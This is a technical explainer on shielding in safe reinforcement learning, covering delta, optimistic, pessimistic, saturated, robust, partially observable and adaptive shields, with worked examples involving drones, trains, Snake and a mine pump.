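x(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′, h − 1)

x(s, h) = min x(s, a, h) if s is not bad and h > 0

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the available actions a.

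Suppose that on the drone's map the gust from the south-west comes 5% of the time, the drone can fly only north or east, and cells 3B and 4B are harmless. In 4A with one step left, flying east has a risk of 1 and flying north a risk of 0.05, so x(4A, 1) = 0.05. In 3A with two steps left, flying east takes the drone to 4A with probability 0.95 and, if the gust comes, to 4B, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Flying north leads to 3B or 4B, so its risk is 0, and x(3A, 2) = 0.

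The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. When the exact values require too much computation, the shield needs upper bounds on them, because an underestimate could allow a dangerous action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses interval iteration to obtain such bounds on problems that range from 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with about 100,000.

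### The delta-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues turned these probabilities into a rule for blocking actions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). The designer picks a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows action a in state s if

δ · x(s, a, h) ≤ x(s, h)

The right-hand side is the risk of the safest available action. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The shield always allows the safest action, so the learner always has at least one action to take.

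A designer can instead set a fixed limit, such as 0.05, and block every action whose risk exceeds it. This is easier to interpret, but if every available action exceeds the limit, the shield blocks them all. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield should then allow the safest one.

When the safest action carries no risk, the delta-shield blocks every risky action for any positive δ, as a classical shield would. In 3A, flying north has a risk of 0, so the shield blocks flying east, which has a risk of 0.0475, even if δ is 0.001. Heck and colleagues therefore also test an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio.

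With either rule, the shield ignores dangers beyond the horizon and may let the learner reach a situation where every action is risky. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the threshold as the learner becomes more proficient, although the convergence proof for shielded learners requires a fixed shield.

### Computing the risk during operation

A shield computed in advance needs a risk value for every action in every state, including states the system will never visit. In the two-player game of Snake, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the snakes. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the values while the system runs. The method suits agents that decide only occasionally. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the shield can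 calculate in the meantime.

In Snake, the learner chooses its direction at crossings. When its snake enters a corridor, the program works out where both snakes could be when it reaches the next crossing, using a model of how likely the opponent is to take each turn. From each of these positions, it follows every possible continuation for h more turns. This produces a small MDP with no loops, and a program called Storm computes the lowest achievable collision risk for each way out of the crossing. The shield then applies the delta rule. If the opponent chooses a turn while the learner's snake is still in the corridor, the program can repeat the calculation with that turn known.

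Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon from 10 to 29 and for two snake lengths. Up to a horizon of 17, every calculation took less than a second. At 20, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues computed a shield in advance for a similar game, which took about six hours with a horizon of only 10.

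Computing online saves most of that work, because the program analyses only the decisions that the agent reaches. It also needs no large table of stored results and can handle a map that changes. The main drawback is that computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. At horizons close to 30, calculations took more than 10 seconds on average, and the slowest took minutes. That might suit a factory robot whose tasks take that long, but not a drone in a gusty street. The method also doesn't guarantee a maximum calculation time, so the agent has to be able to wait safely. If the agent must decide at every step, it has almost no time to calculate and many more possible futures to cover.

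In an experiment with a horizon of 15, the shielded snake lost no game to a collision during training. This does not guarantee that it never will, because the online shield still evaluates each decision separately.

### Why small risks add up

An example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem with judging each decision separately. The designer wants the probability of a crash within four steps to be at most 0.1. At each step the learner can take action A, which is harmless, or action B. Suppose B causes a crash with probability 0.1. A policy that takes B at most once meets the limit.

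When the learner proposes B, the shield calculates the risk on the assumption that the learner will act as safely as possible afterwards, which means taking A. The risk is therefore 0.1, and the shield allows B. At the next step, if the drone is still flying, the same calculation gives the same answer. A learner that takes B all four times avoids a crash with probability 0.9⁴, so its total risk is

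1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

which is more than three times the limit, although the shield checked every action. Classical shields don't have this problem because any number of zero risks still add up to zero. A check of one action at a time is enough to keep the total at zero, but not to keep it at 0.1.

The designer could forbid B. That would work here, but in general it can block every action even when acceptable policies exist. The shield could instead allow B only once. This keeps the total within the limit, but such rules are hard to compute, and they restrict a drone because of risks it took earlier and survived. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favors letting the learner take B each time, even though the total may then exceed the limit.

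Heck and colleagues prove that the delta-shield can fail to enforce a risk limit even on a single action. If the limit is 0.1, δ is 0.5, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14, the shield allows the riskier action because 0.5 × 0.14 is 0.07, which is less than the safest action's risk. The shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk and the only alternative has a risk of exactly 0.1, no policy can break the limit, but the shield still blocks the alternative. The delta-shield is therefore a heuristic that can reduce risk, but δ does not bound the probability of a crash.

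### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues show that no shielding rule can fully solve this problem. They define safety and maximal permissiveness using a limit ν on total risk, which is the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the start. A shield is safe if every policy, once shielded, has a total risk of at most ν. It is maximally permissive if it never changes a policy whose total risk is already at most ν. The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0, but for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

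Their example for ν = 0.5 needs only five states. From the start, the system moves to a state on the left or a state on the right, each with probability 0.5. In either state the learner can make a harmless move, which ends the episode safely, or a fatal one, which leads to the bad state for certain. There are four policies that make no random choices:

| Move on the left | Move on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
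|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

If a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, it must change the last row's policy somewhere, since the total risk would otherwise be 1.

If the shield changes the move on the left, it also changes the policy in the second row. When the system goes left, both policies have the same history and propose the same fatal move, so the shield cannot tell them apart. The second-row policy was within the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive. If the shield changes the move on the right instead, the same argument applies to the policy in the third row. Blocking the fatal move only some of the time does not help, because it still changes a policy that the shield should have left alone.

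The proof works because the shield observes only one path, while the total risk is a sum over all paths. Whether the fatal move on the left is acceptable depends on what the learner would have done on the right. The shield did not observe that in this episode, because the system went left, and more computing power would not supply the missing information.

To extend the result to other limits, Heck and colleagues put a random step before the example. For a limit of 0.1, the system could crash immediately with probability 0.05, enter the example with probability 0.1 and otherwise end safely. If r is the risk within the example, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.1r, which is at most 0.1 if and only if r is at most 0.5.

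The theorem applies to shields whose only information about a policy is the choices it has made so far. A designer can avoid it by changing the learner. Heck and colleagues describe *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as training policies that account for their own safety budget. Such a method gives up an advantage of ordinary shields, which work with any policy, however it was trained.

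### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that has to work with any policy must give up part of its guarantee of either safety or permissiveness. Heck and colleagues construct one shield that keeps the full guarantee of permissiveness and another that keeps the full guarantee of safety. Both keep a record of the learner's past choices, and each choice is recorded as the probabilities that the policy gives to all the available actions. A policy that takes a risky action one time in ten has risked less than a policy that always takes it, even if both happen to take it on a given occasion.

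The optimistic shield assumes that the learner would have acted as safely as possible on every path that did not occur. It adds up the incurred risk:

Σ Pr(Hₖ) [ Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ) ]

The sum runs over the steps k so far. Pr(Hₖ) is the probability of the path up to step k, dₖ is the learner's choice in state sₖ, and Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the risk of making that choice and then acting as safely as possible. The term in brackets is therefore the risk that the choice adds. The shield allows a choice if the sum stays within ν − V_min(s₀), the gap between the limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start.

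The pessimistic shield assumes that the learner would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It uses V_max and Q_max, the highest risks that any later behaviour could produce, and adds up the incurred safety:

Σ Pr(Hₖ) [ V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ) ]

It allows a risky choice only if this sum is at least V_max(s₀) − ν, so in effect the learner must forgo some risks before it can take others.

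One of their examples amounts to a flight with three stages, each of which can carry a 0.1 risk of a crash. The learner can avoid the risk in the first two stages but not in the third, so the lowest total risk is 0.1 and the highest is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Suppose the limit on total risk is 0.2 and the learner tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first risk.

The optimistic shield starts with a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It allows the coin toss, which uses 0.045 of that budget. If the learner then always takes the second risk, the amount used reaches 0.0855 on the path where the drone took and survived the first risk, and 0.09 on the path where it avoided it. Both are within the budget, so the shield allows the second risk on both paths. But the policy's total risk includes the extra risk on both paths and comes to about 0.23, which is over the limit of 0.2.

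The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss provides only 0.0405, so the shield makes the learner avoid the first risk. This provides 0.081, so the learner may take the second risk. The total risk is 0.19, just within the limit of 0.2.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices it allows along any one path could have come from an acceptable policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, and it blocks a choice only when the choices so far could have come from an unacceptable policy. Both shields need little computation once the program has calculated the minimum and maximum risks.

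### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is often stricter than necessary. In the example with the left and right states, it blocks both fatal moves, although allowing one of them would still keep the total risk at 0.5. A shield that allows the fatal move only in the left state is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated.

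An environment usually has many saturated shields. In the example, the shield could allow the fatal move only on the right, or it could allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. The safety limit does not determine which one to use, so something else has to determine where the learner may take risks.

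| Shield | Is the total risk always within ν? | Fatal moves allowed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | Neither |
| Delta (δ > 0) | No | Neither |
| Optimistic | No | Both |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Neither |
| Saturated | Yes | One, or a share of each |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but their proof gives no general algorithm for finding one. They therefore approach a saturated shield gradually, using records of what a learner tries to do.

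### Building a shield from recorded choices

The offline construction starts from a log of histories, each with the choice the learner proposed at that point. The initial shield allows only the safest actions. The program then goes through the log and tentatively allows each proposed choice, along with the earlier choices that led to it. It calculates the highest total risk that any policy could reach under the enlarged shield. If this risk is at most ν, the program keeps the addition. Otherwise, it discards it.

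In the left-and-right example, suppose the log contains the fatal move on the left, then the fatal move on the right. The program accepts the first, which brings the worst-case risk to 0.5, and rejects the second, which would bring it to 1. If the order were reversed, it would accept the fatal move on the right instead. A poor choice early in the log can therefore use up the allowance needed for a better one later.

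Every shield produced along the way is safe. On every entry in the log, the finished shield also makes the same decision as some saturated shield. Outside the log, it allows only the safest actions or mixtures of choices it has already accepted.

The online construction needs no log. (The Snake shield is "online" in a different sense, because it calculates risks during operation.) In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the program adds the learner's proposals one by one, applying the same check to each. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the learner proposes it, but may allow it in a later episode.

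The program has to wait until the episode ends before updating the shield. If it updated the shield at every step in the left-and-right example, it would allow the fatal move on the left as soon as the system went left. If the system went right, the program would allow the fatal move there too, because nothing on the left would have used up the allowance. Each update would produce a safe shield, but the learner would crash every time.

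The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.01, a learner that trains for 20,000 episodes could crash 200 times on average without violating the guarantee. A designer who can tolerate only one crash in all of training would need a far lower limit, and at very low limits these shields allow little more than classical ones.

### What the shields cost and allow

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated problems: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management task in which the battery must not run out too early, and two drone-delivery grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells. On each problem they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and they built the offline shields from a million steps of recorded behaviour. Each problem had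 at least one policy that could avoid the bad states entirely.

The table gives the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2. Each percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Problem | States | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive delta | Online construction | Offline construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | risk 0, 2% | risk 0.125, 74% | risk 0.125, 94% | risk 0.125, 97% |
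| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | risk 0, 77% | risk 0.479, 100% | risk 0.062, 87% | risk 0.097, 91% |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 0.240 | risk 0, 21% | risk 0.240, 100% | risk 0.160, 54% | risk 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 87,000 | 0.912 | risk 0, 16% | risk 0.139, 92% | risk 0.197, 73% | risk 0.200, 74% |

In the corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices, even though this agent was already within the limit without a shield. But how much a classical shield blocks also depends on the agent. On the large drone grid, it blocked only 1% of the timid agent's choices.

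The additive delta-shield often behaved like a classical shield or like no shield at all, and it twice let the greedy agent exceed the limit. On the large drone grid, it happened to do better than the constructed shields, allowing more choices at a lower risk. The original delta-shield behaved exactly like the classical one throughout, because the safest policy had no risk. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical one did. The optimistic shield sometimes gave very little protection. On the large drone grid with a limit of 0.01, for example, the random agent still reached a bad state in about 78% of episodes.

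Therefore, only the constructed shields could both guarantee the limit and allow much more than a classical shield, but they did not always allow more. On the small drone grid, the shield built from a million recorded steps of the random agent allowed no more of the agent's choices than the classical shield did, even with a limit of 0.2. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so what the program learns about one history seldom applies to the next.

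Heck and colleagues also built memoryless shields, which evaluate a choice using only the current state. A choice accepted in a state is accepted however the learner reached that state, so the shield needs fewer examples, but it cannot reserve risky choices for learners that have taken little risk so far. With the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed 24% of choices on the small drone grid, compared with 66% for the offline shield with full histories. In power management, it allowed slightly more choices than the shield with histories.

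The constructed shields that store full histories added between 40 and 432 megabytes to the simulator's memory use, while the classical, delta, optimistic and pessimistic shields added less than 14. In most cases, the offline shields came close to their highest permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. On one processor core, the online construction handled between 700 and 1,800 queries a second, including the time for the simulation, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. The online construction slows down as episodes get longer, and on the small drone grid its rate fell from 2,200 queries a second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

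## What can be proved when the model is learned, incomplete or partly hidden

The probabilistic shields described so far need the exact probability of every transition that matters for safety, which few designers know. Other shields have proofs that require less knowledge but need something else instead. For example, a designer who does not know the probabilities has to supply samples, and one who does not know how well a train brakes has to supply an equation for its braking. Some of these shields also change while the system is running, so their proofs have to cover the moment of change.

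### Ranges instead of estimates

Suppose a drone makes 200 flights north from cell 4A in a simulator, and a gust carries it into the building on 10 of them. The simplest approach is to set the probability of such a gust to 10/200, or 0.05, and build the shield as before. But the true probability could be 0.08, and the shield would then allow more risk than the designer intended.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use ranges instead. Their model is a robust MDP, which gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities:

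𝒫(s, a) = { μ : L(s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ U(s′) for every s′ }

Here μ is one possible assignment of probabilities to the next states s′, and L and U are the ends of a confidence interval calculated from the samples. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ and the model has ψ transitions, all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

Because the errors add up, large models need many samples. If a result has not occurred in N samples, the upper end of its interval is

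1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

Suppose no gust occurs in 200 flights. With 95% confidence in this interval alone, the upper limit on the probability of a gust is 1.8%. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence in all the intervals together, the error probability allowed for each interval, τ, falls from 0.05 to 0.00005 and the limit rises to 5.2%. Lowering the limit to about 0.05% takes 20,000 flights without a gust.

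No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The designer therefore has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.01 and the same τ, 1,055 flights that all end in the same cell are enough to rule out any other result. But samples cannot confirm the minimum. If the drone's motor fails once in a million steps, a shield built with a minimum of 0.01 may fail to account for motor failure.

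### The violation budget

The shield gives the learner a violation budget y, which is the probability of breaking the specification that it may still use up. The budget starts at the designer's limit p. Whenever the learner picks an action, it also picks a new budget v(s′) for each state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts action a if

max Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

where the maximum runs over all μ in 𝒫(s, a). The expected next budget may therefore not exceed the current one, even if the true probabilities are the worst in the range. If the learner chooses at random among several actions, the average of their worst cases must be at most y.

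The learner must set each new budget v(s′) to at least β(s′). The program calculates β(s) for each state s as an upper bound on the risk that remains if the learner acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are the worst in the range. Once the system has broken the specification, β is 1.

Suppose the drone in 4A has a budget of 0.10, and the range for the gust is 0.02 to 0.08. If it flies north, it either crashes, in which case the new budget is 1, or reaches 4B with a new budget v. The worst case is a gust probability of 0.08, so the shield requires

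0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × v ≤ 0.10

which means that v can be at most 0.0217. The shield allows the flight if β(4B) is no higher than this. Once the drone is in 4B, it cannot simply take another risk of the same size, because 0.08 is more than 0.0217. It could take the risk with probability 0.27 and a harmless action otherwise, which would use up the whole budget.

A shield built on the point estimate would require only that 0.05 + 0.95v ≤ 0.10, so v could be as high as 0.0526. If the gust's true probability is 0.08, the total risk could then reach 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0526, or about 0.128, above the 0.10 limit.

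The rule keeps the probability of breaking the specification at or below p. The expected budget starts at p and never rises, whichever probabilities in the range are the true ones. Every run that breaks the specification ends with a budget of 1, so if more than a share p of runs did so, the expected budget would exceed p. The learner also always has an acceptable action, because the safest action keeps the expected value of β within the current budget.

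*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used the same kind of budget with exact probabilities. In both cases, the learner must divide its budget among the possible next states before one of them occurs. The impossibility theorem for shields that use only the path taken therefore does not apply to them.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. If a policy stays within the limit p for every model in the range, the shield allows either that policy or another that earns nearly as much reward. The difference in reward depends on how precisely the program has calculated β, and it can be large if p is only slightly above the lowest achievable risk. The shield may still block a policy that is safe in the real environment but not in every model in the range, though this happens less often as more samples narrow the range. The converse also requires each abstract history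 to correspond to only one real history, because otherwise the shield cannot certify a policy that behaves differently in states the abstraction merges.

The result contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. A designer might have 95% confidence that the risk per episode is at most 5%. This means that up to 5% of episodes may go wrong when the ranges are correct. However, up to one data set in twenty could produce ranges that miss the true model, and in that case the result does not limit the risk.

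### Tests against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on six simulated tasks. One shield had the true transition probabilities and one used point estimates. The other two used ranges, one with a list of possible transitions and the other with only a minimum probability. The tasks were two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. Each state-action pair was sampled between 10 and 20,000 times, and the ranges had an overall confidence of 95%.

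In Pac-Man, the coins on the map's 28 free cells can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, but they do not affect safety. The shield therefore uses an abstraction that leaves out the coins and tracks only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states.

With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on point estimates frequently broke the safety limit, although their learners often earned high rewards. The shields built on ranges met the limit whenever the program could construct them. With too few samples it sometimes could not, because the ranges were so wide that no policy was certain to meet the limit. This happened in a version of Pac-Man in which one move in ten does not go as intended. As the number of samples grew, the rewards came close to those earned under the shield with the true probabilities.

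These tests are too small to check the guarantee closely. Each evaluation used 15 episodes with three random seeds, so one collision changes an evaluation's measured rate by almost 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit in ordinary Pac-Man. The evidence against point estimates is stronger, because frequent violations show up even in a few episodes.

All the samples came from a simulator that could try any action in any state. Sampling each of the five actions 20,000 times in each of the bomb grid's 225 cells would take 22.5 million trials. With a real drone, 20,000 flights north from 4A, each with a 5% chance of a gust, would cause about 1,000 crashes, which safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

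A designer can gather samples more safely from a simulator or from records of earlier flights. With a simulator, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those in the real town. Flight records describe the real town, but careful pilots will rarely have tried the dangerous actions. If an action has no samples, the range for each possible result is 0 to 1, so the shield treats the worst result as certain. This is safe, but the learner may then never gather the data that would show the action to be harmless. If the designer recalculates the ranges as new data arrive, each update could introduce an error, so the 5% allowance for error has to be divided among all the updates.

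### When the learner cannot see its own state

A drone in fog may be unable to determine which cell it is in. The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the learner receives an observation z, such as a blurred camera image, that depends on the state but may not identify it. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* needs a list of every transition that can occur, but not the transition probabilities.

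The shield keeps track of the set B of all states the system could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. The calculation only needs to know which probabilities are zero. A set is winning if some policy is certain to stay safe from every state in it, without ever learning more than its observations reveal. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is also winning.

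Suppose the drone could be in 3A or 4A. Flying east would be harmless in 3A but would hit a building in 4A, so the shield blocks it, even if 3A is far more likely. If the drone then sees a landmark visible only from 3A, the shield rules out 4A and allows the drone to fly east. The shield can ignore the probabilities here because whether a zero-risk policy exists depends only on which states are possible.

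The specification can also require the drone to reach a goal with probability 1, in which case the shield keeps it out of dead ends. The list of transitions must then be exact, because a transition that never happens could look like a way out of a dead end. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the list may include such transitions, which at worst make the shield stricter. With an exact list, a learner that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, but the proof gives no limit on how long it takes.

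The proofs also assume that the observation function O is correct. If a faulty sensor gives a reading that is impossible in the drone's true cell according to the model, the shield removes that cell from B and no longer protects against dangers there.

A POMDP with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the computation can be very large. But a satisfiability solver computed the shield for each of the paper's six grid tasks within a few minutes, including one with 4,232 states. The table shows how often a learner using REINFORCE broke the specification. The figures are averages over the six tasks, with 5,000 episodes and at most one violation per episode.

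| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield had the simulator's own list of transitions, so the zeros confirm that the software behaves as proved. The last row gives some support for phasing a shield out gradually when a few violations are acceptable.

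Learners that received the set B as an extra input but had no shield often learned faster than learners without B. They still broke the specification, because B gives the drone's possible positions but not where an action will lead. The shield helped most in a maze of traps, where a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one. In a task where the learner had to escape from a faster robot, the shield rarely blocked an action, and it raised a random policy's chance of reaching the exit only from about 1% to 8%.

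### Learning the physics during operation

A shield can also start with cautious assumptions and relax them as the system gathers measurements. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The designer knows the form of the equation that links the commanded acceleration u to the actual acceleration a,

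a = θu + φ

but not the values of θ and φ. The strongest braking command is u = −B. If θ is at least θ_low and φ at most φ_high, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. From position x and speed v, it can therefore stop in time if

x + v² / 2(θ_low·B − φ_high) ≤ e

The shield allows an acceleration only if this condition will still hold at the next control step.

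Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5, and the shield has to reserve 400 metres for stopping. If later measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 235 metres.

To improve the bounds, the program compares accelerations measured under different commands. For two measurements ωᵢ and ωⱼ taken under commands uᵢ and uⱼ, the ratio (ωⱼ − ωᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ) equals θ apart from measurement noise, and the program can combine many such ratios. The designer has to state how the noise is distributed and prove that each rule for updating a bound is sound. The software generates the formulas to be proved. Noise can still produce a wrong bound by chance, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

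The current state remains safe after each update because Feng and colleagues require that better knowledge never removes a state from the set the shield considers safe. If the train could stop within 400 metres according to the old bounds, it can still do so according to the new ones, so the usual proof by induction continues across the update.

The same requirement makes the method unsuitable for some systems that change over time. The program can only tighten a bound, and θ and φ are constants. If the brakes wear out or the rails become wet, a bound that was correct may become wrong, and the program cannot loosen it.

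Feng and colleagues allow for quantities that vary along the track, such as its slope. The designer supplies a limit, k, on how much the slope's effect can change per metre, so a measurement at one point also gives a bound at other points, which weakens with distance. If the slope adds at most 0.05 metres per second squared at one point and k is 0.0001, it adds at most 0.10 at a point 500 metres further on. An expert must write the proofs for such models in a special logic for systems that combine computer control with physical motion, and can check them with a proof assistant.

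Waga and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without such equations. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write that Waga and colleagues' method learns an automaton of the environment and updates it during deployment, and that methods of this kind typically recover strong guarantees only once the learned model has converged sufficiently. Before then, there is no comparable proof that the shield will block a dangerous action the first time the learner tries it.

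### When new obstacles appear

Sometimes the designer knows how the system moves but not what it will have to avoid. A robot exploring a building, for example, discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. Each discovery changes the safety specification, and computing a new shield from scratch may take too long.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area around the robot into cells and compute one shield in advance for each cell that could contain an obstacle. With 400 cells, this takes 400 computations, whereas preparing for every combination of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰. When the robot detects obstacles in several cells, the program combines the corresponding shields and allows only the actions that all of them allow.

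Combining the shields for individual obstacles is not quite enough, because shields that are each correct can together leave the robot no action. For example, one obstacle might leave only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore removes states with no available action, then removes every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an action. Corsi and colleagues prove that this produces the same maximally permissive shield as computing it from scratch.

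The new shield may still not cover the robot's current position, because the old one could have let the robot drive towards a gap that turns out to be blocked. Corsi and colleagues solve this by treating everything outside the sensor's range as an obstacle, so every shield keeps the robot inside an area it has already scanned. If the next shield does not cover the robot's position, the program keeps using the old one until a later shield does. The full guarantee therefore holds each time the shield changes, but only if obstacles never move. A person who walks into the area after the robot has scanned it could make the old shield unsafe.

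The tests covered 70 randomly generated navigation problems with a simulated vehicle. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the fineness of the grid. During operation, each shield update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, and was up to five times as fast as computing the shield from scratch. This may still be too slow for the simulated vehicle, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Unlike a simulation, which can wait for the calculation, a real robot would have to keep moving under the old shield. The simulated vehicle also sometimes got stuck, which is safe but does not complete the task.

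### When the environment breaks the rules

The methods above let a shield learn facts that its designer left open. The problem is harder when the environment does something the designer ruled out. In the classical construction, the game then counts as won and the shield stops blocking anything. Georgescu and colleagues instead repair the specification while the system is running.

They write specifications as a set of assumptions about the environment and a set of guarantees that the system must provide if the assumptions hold. Their main example is a pump in a mine. Water must not flood the mine, but running the pump near methane could cause an explosion. The guarantees are

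G (water → X pump)

G (methane → X ¬pump)

so the pump must be on one step after high water and off one step after methane. The designer assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the original proof no longer covers anything the shield does.

A monitor watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the learner, and a program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. It then checks whether the system can still provide all the guarantees. If not, it works out how the environment could force a violation and weakens the guarantees until that is no longer possible. In the mine, the first guarantee becomes

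G ((water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

so that the pump may stay off when there is methane.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that some strategy can meet the repaired specification and that the system's current state belongs to the new winning region, so the learner can continue without running out of actions. The shield also keeps it out of states from which it could no longer reach its goals. However, the original safety guarantee may not hold after the repair. The program tries small changes first, but if they all fail, it can end up with a guarantee that is always true and so forbids nothing. Logic alone also cannot determine which guarantee to weaken. Keeping the pump on when methane is present would also resolve the conflict, and the example's designers avoid this only because they consider an explosion worse than a flood.

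Another difficulty is that the proof covers the system only once the repair is finished, and a drone, for example, cannot stop in mid-air while a program rewrites its rules. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can be slow for large specifications.

Keeping goals reachable also requires assumptions that a monitor cannot fully check. If the specification requires that high water always clears eventually, the designer must assume that the methane will repeatedly disappear for at least two steps in a row. This assumption is a liveness property, so the monitor can never establish that it has been violated and can only warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time.

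In the experiment, learners trained in a simulated mine where water and methane never occurred together, then worked in one where the two sometimes did. The table gives the average rewards in the changed mine (closer to zero is better) and the share of runs that met the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that met the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, original specification | −821 | 0% |
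| Fixed strategy, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with a repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The fixed shield in the table enforced both original guarantees and let any action through when they conflicted. Two unshielded learners, trained to keep a cost below a limit, met the guarantees during training but in only about 1% of runs in the changed mine. The repairing shield reduced reward only slightly by comparison, though the test involved a single broken assumption with a simple fix.

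A second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The submarine used one unit of oxygen per step during training, but two per step during testing once the supply had fallen to 48 units. The two fixed shields that assumed the original rate failed in nearly every test run. The repairing shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every run, by giving up the goal of rescuing divers at some depths. A fixed shield built from the repaired specification also kept it from running out, but its designer had to know about the change in advance. However, the published record of the repair shows that the specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen use. The program removed the assumption that faster use would not happen, and did not have to discover the new rate.

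The change also came early enough for the submarine to surface from any depth. The submarine can dive to a depth of 92 and rises by 4 per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the bottom. At the doubled rate of two units per step, that takes 46 units of oxygen, and it had 48 when the rate changed. If the rate had doubled with only 40 units left, no repair could have let a submarine at the bottom surface in time, although the original shield would have allowed it to be there.

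## What can be proved about asking an expert for help

Suppose a learner faces ten doors. One is fatal, the other nine lead to different rewards, and nothing on the outside shows which is which. A shield would be useless because its model would have to allow for death behind every door, so it would block all ten. An expert who knows what is behind each door could supply the missing information.

A learner that explores alone dies at its first door with probability 1/10. If it survives, the risk is 1/9 at the next new door and 1/8 at the one after that. To be sure of finding the best reward, it has to open all nine safe doors, which it survives only if the fatal door is the last one left. The probability of that is 1/10.

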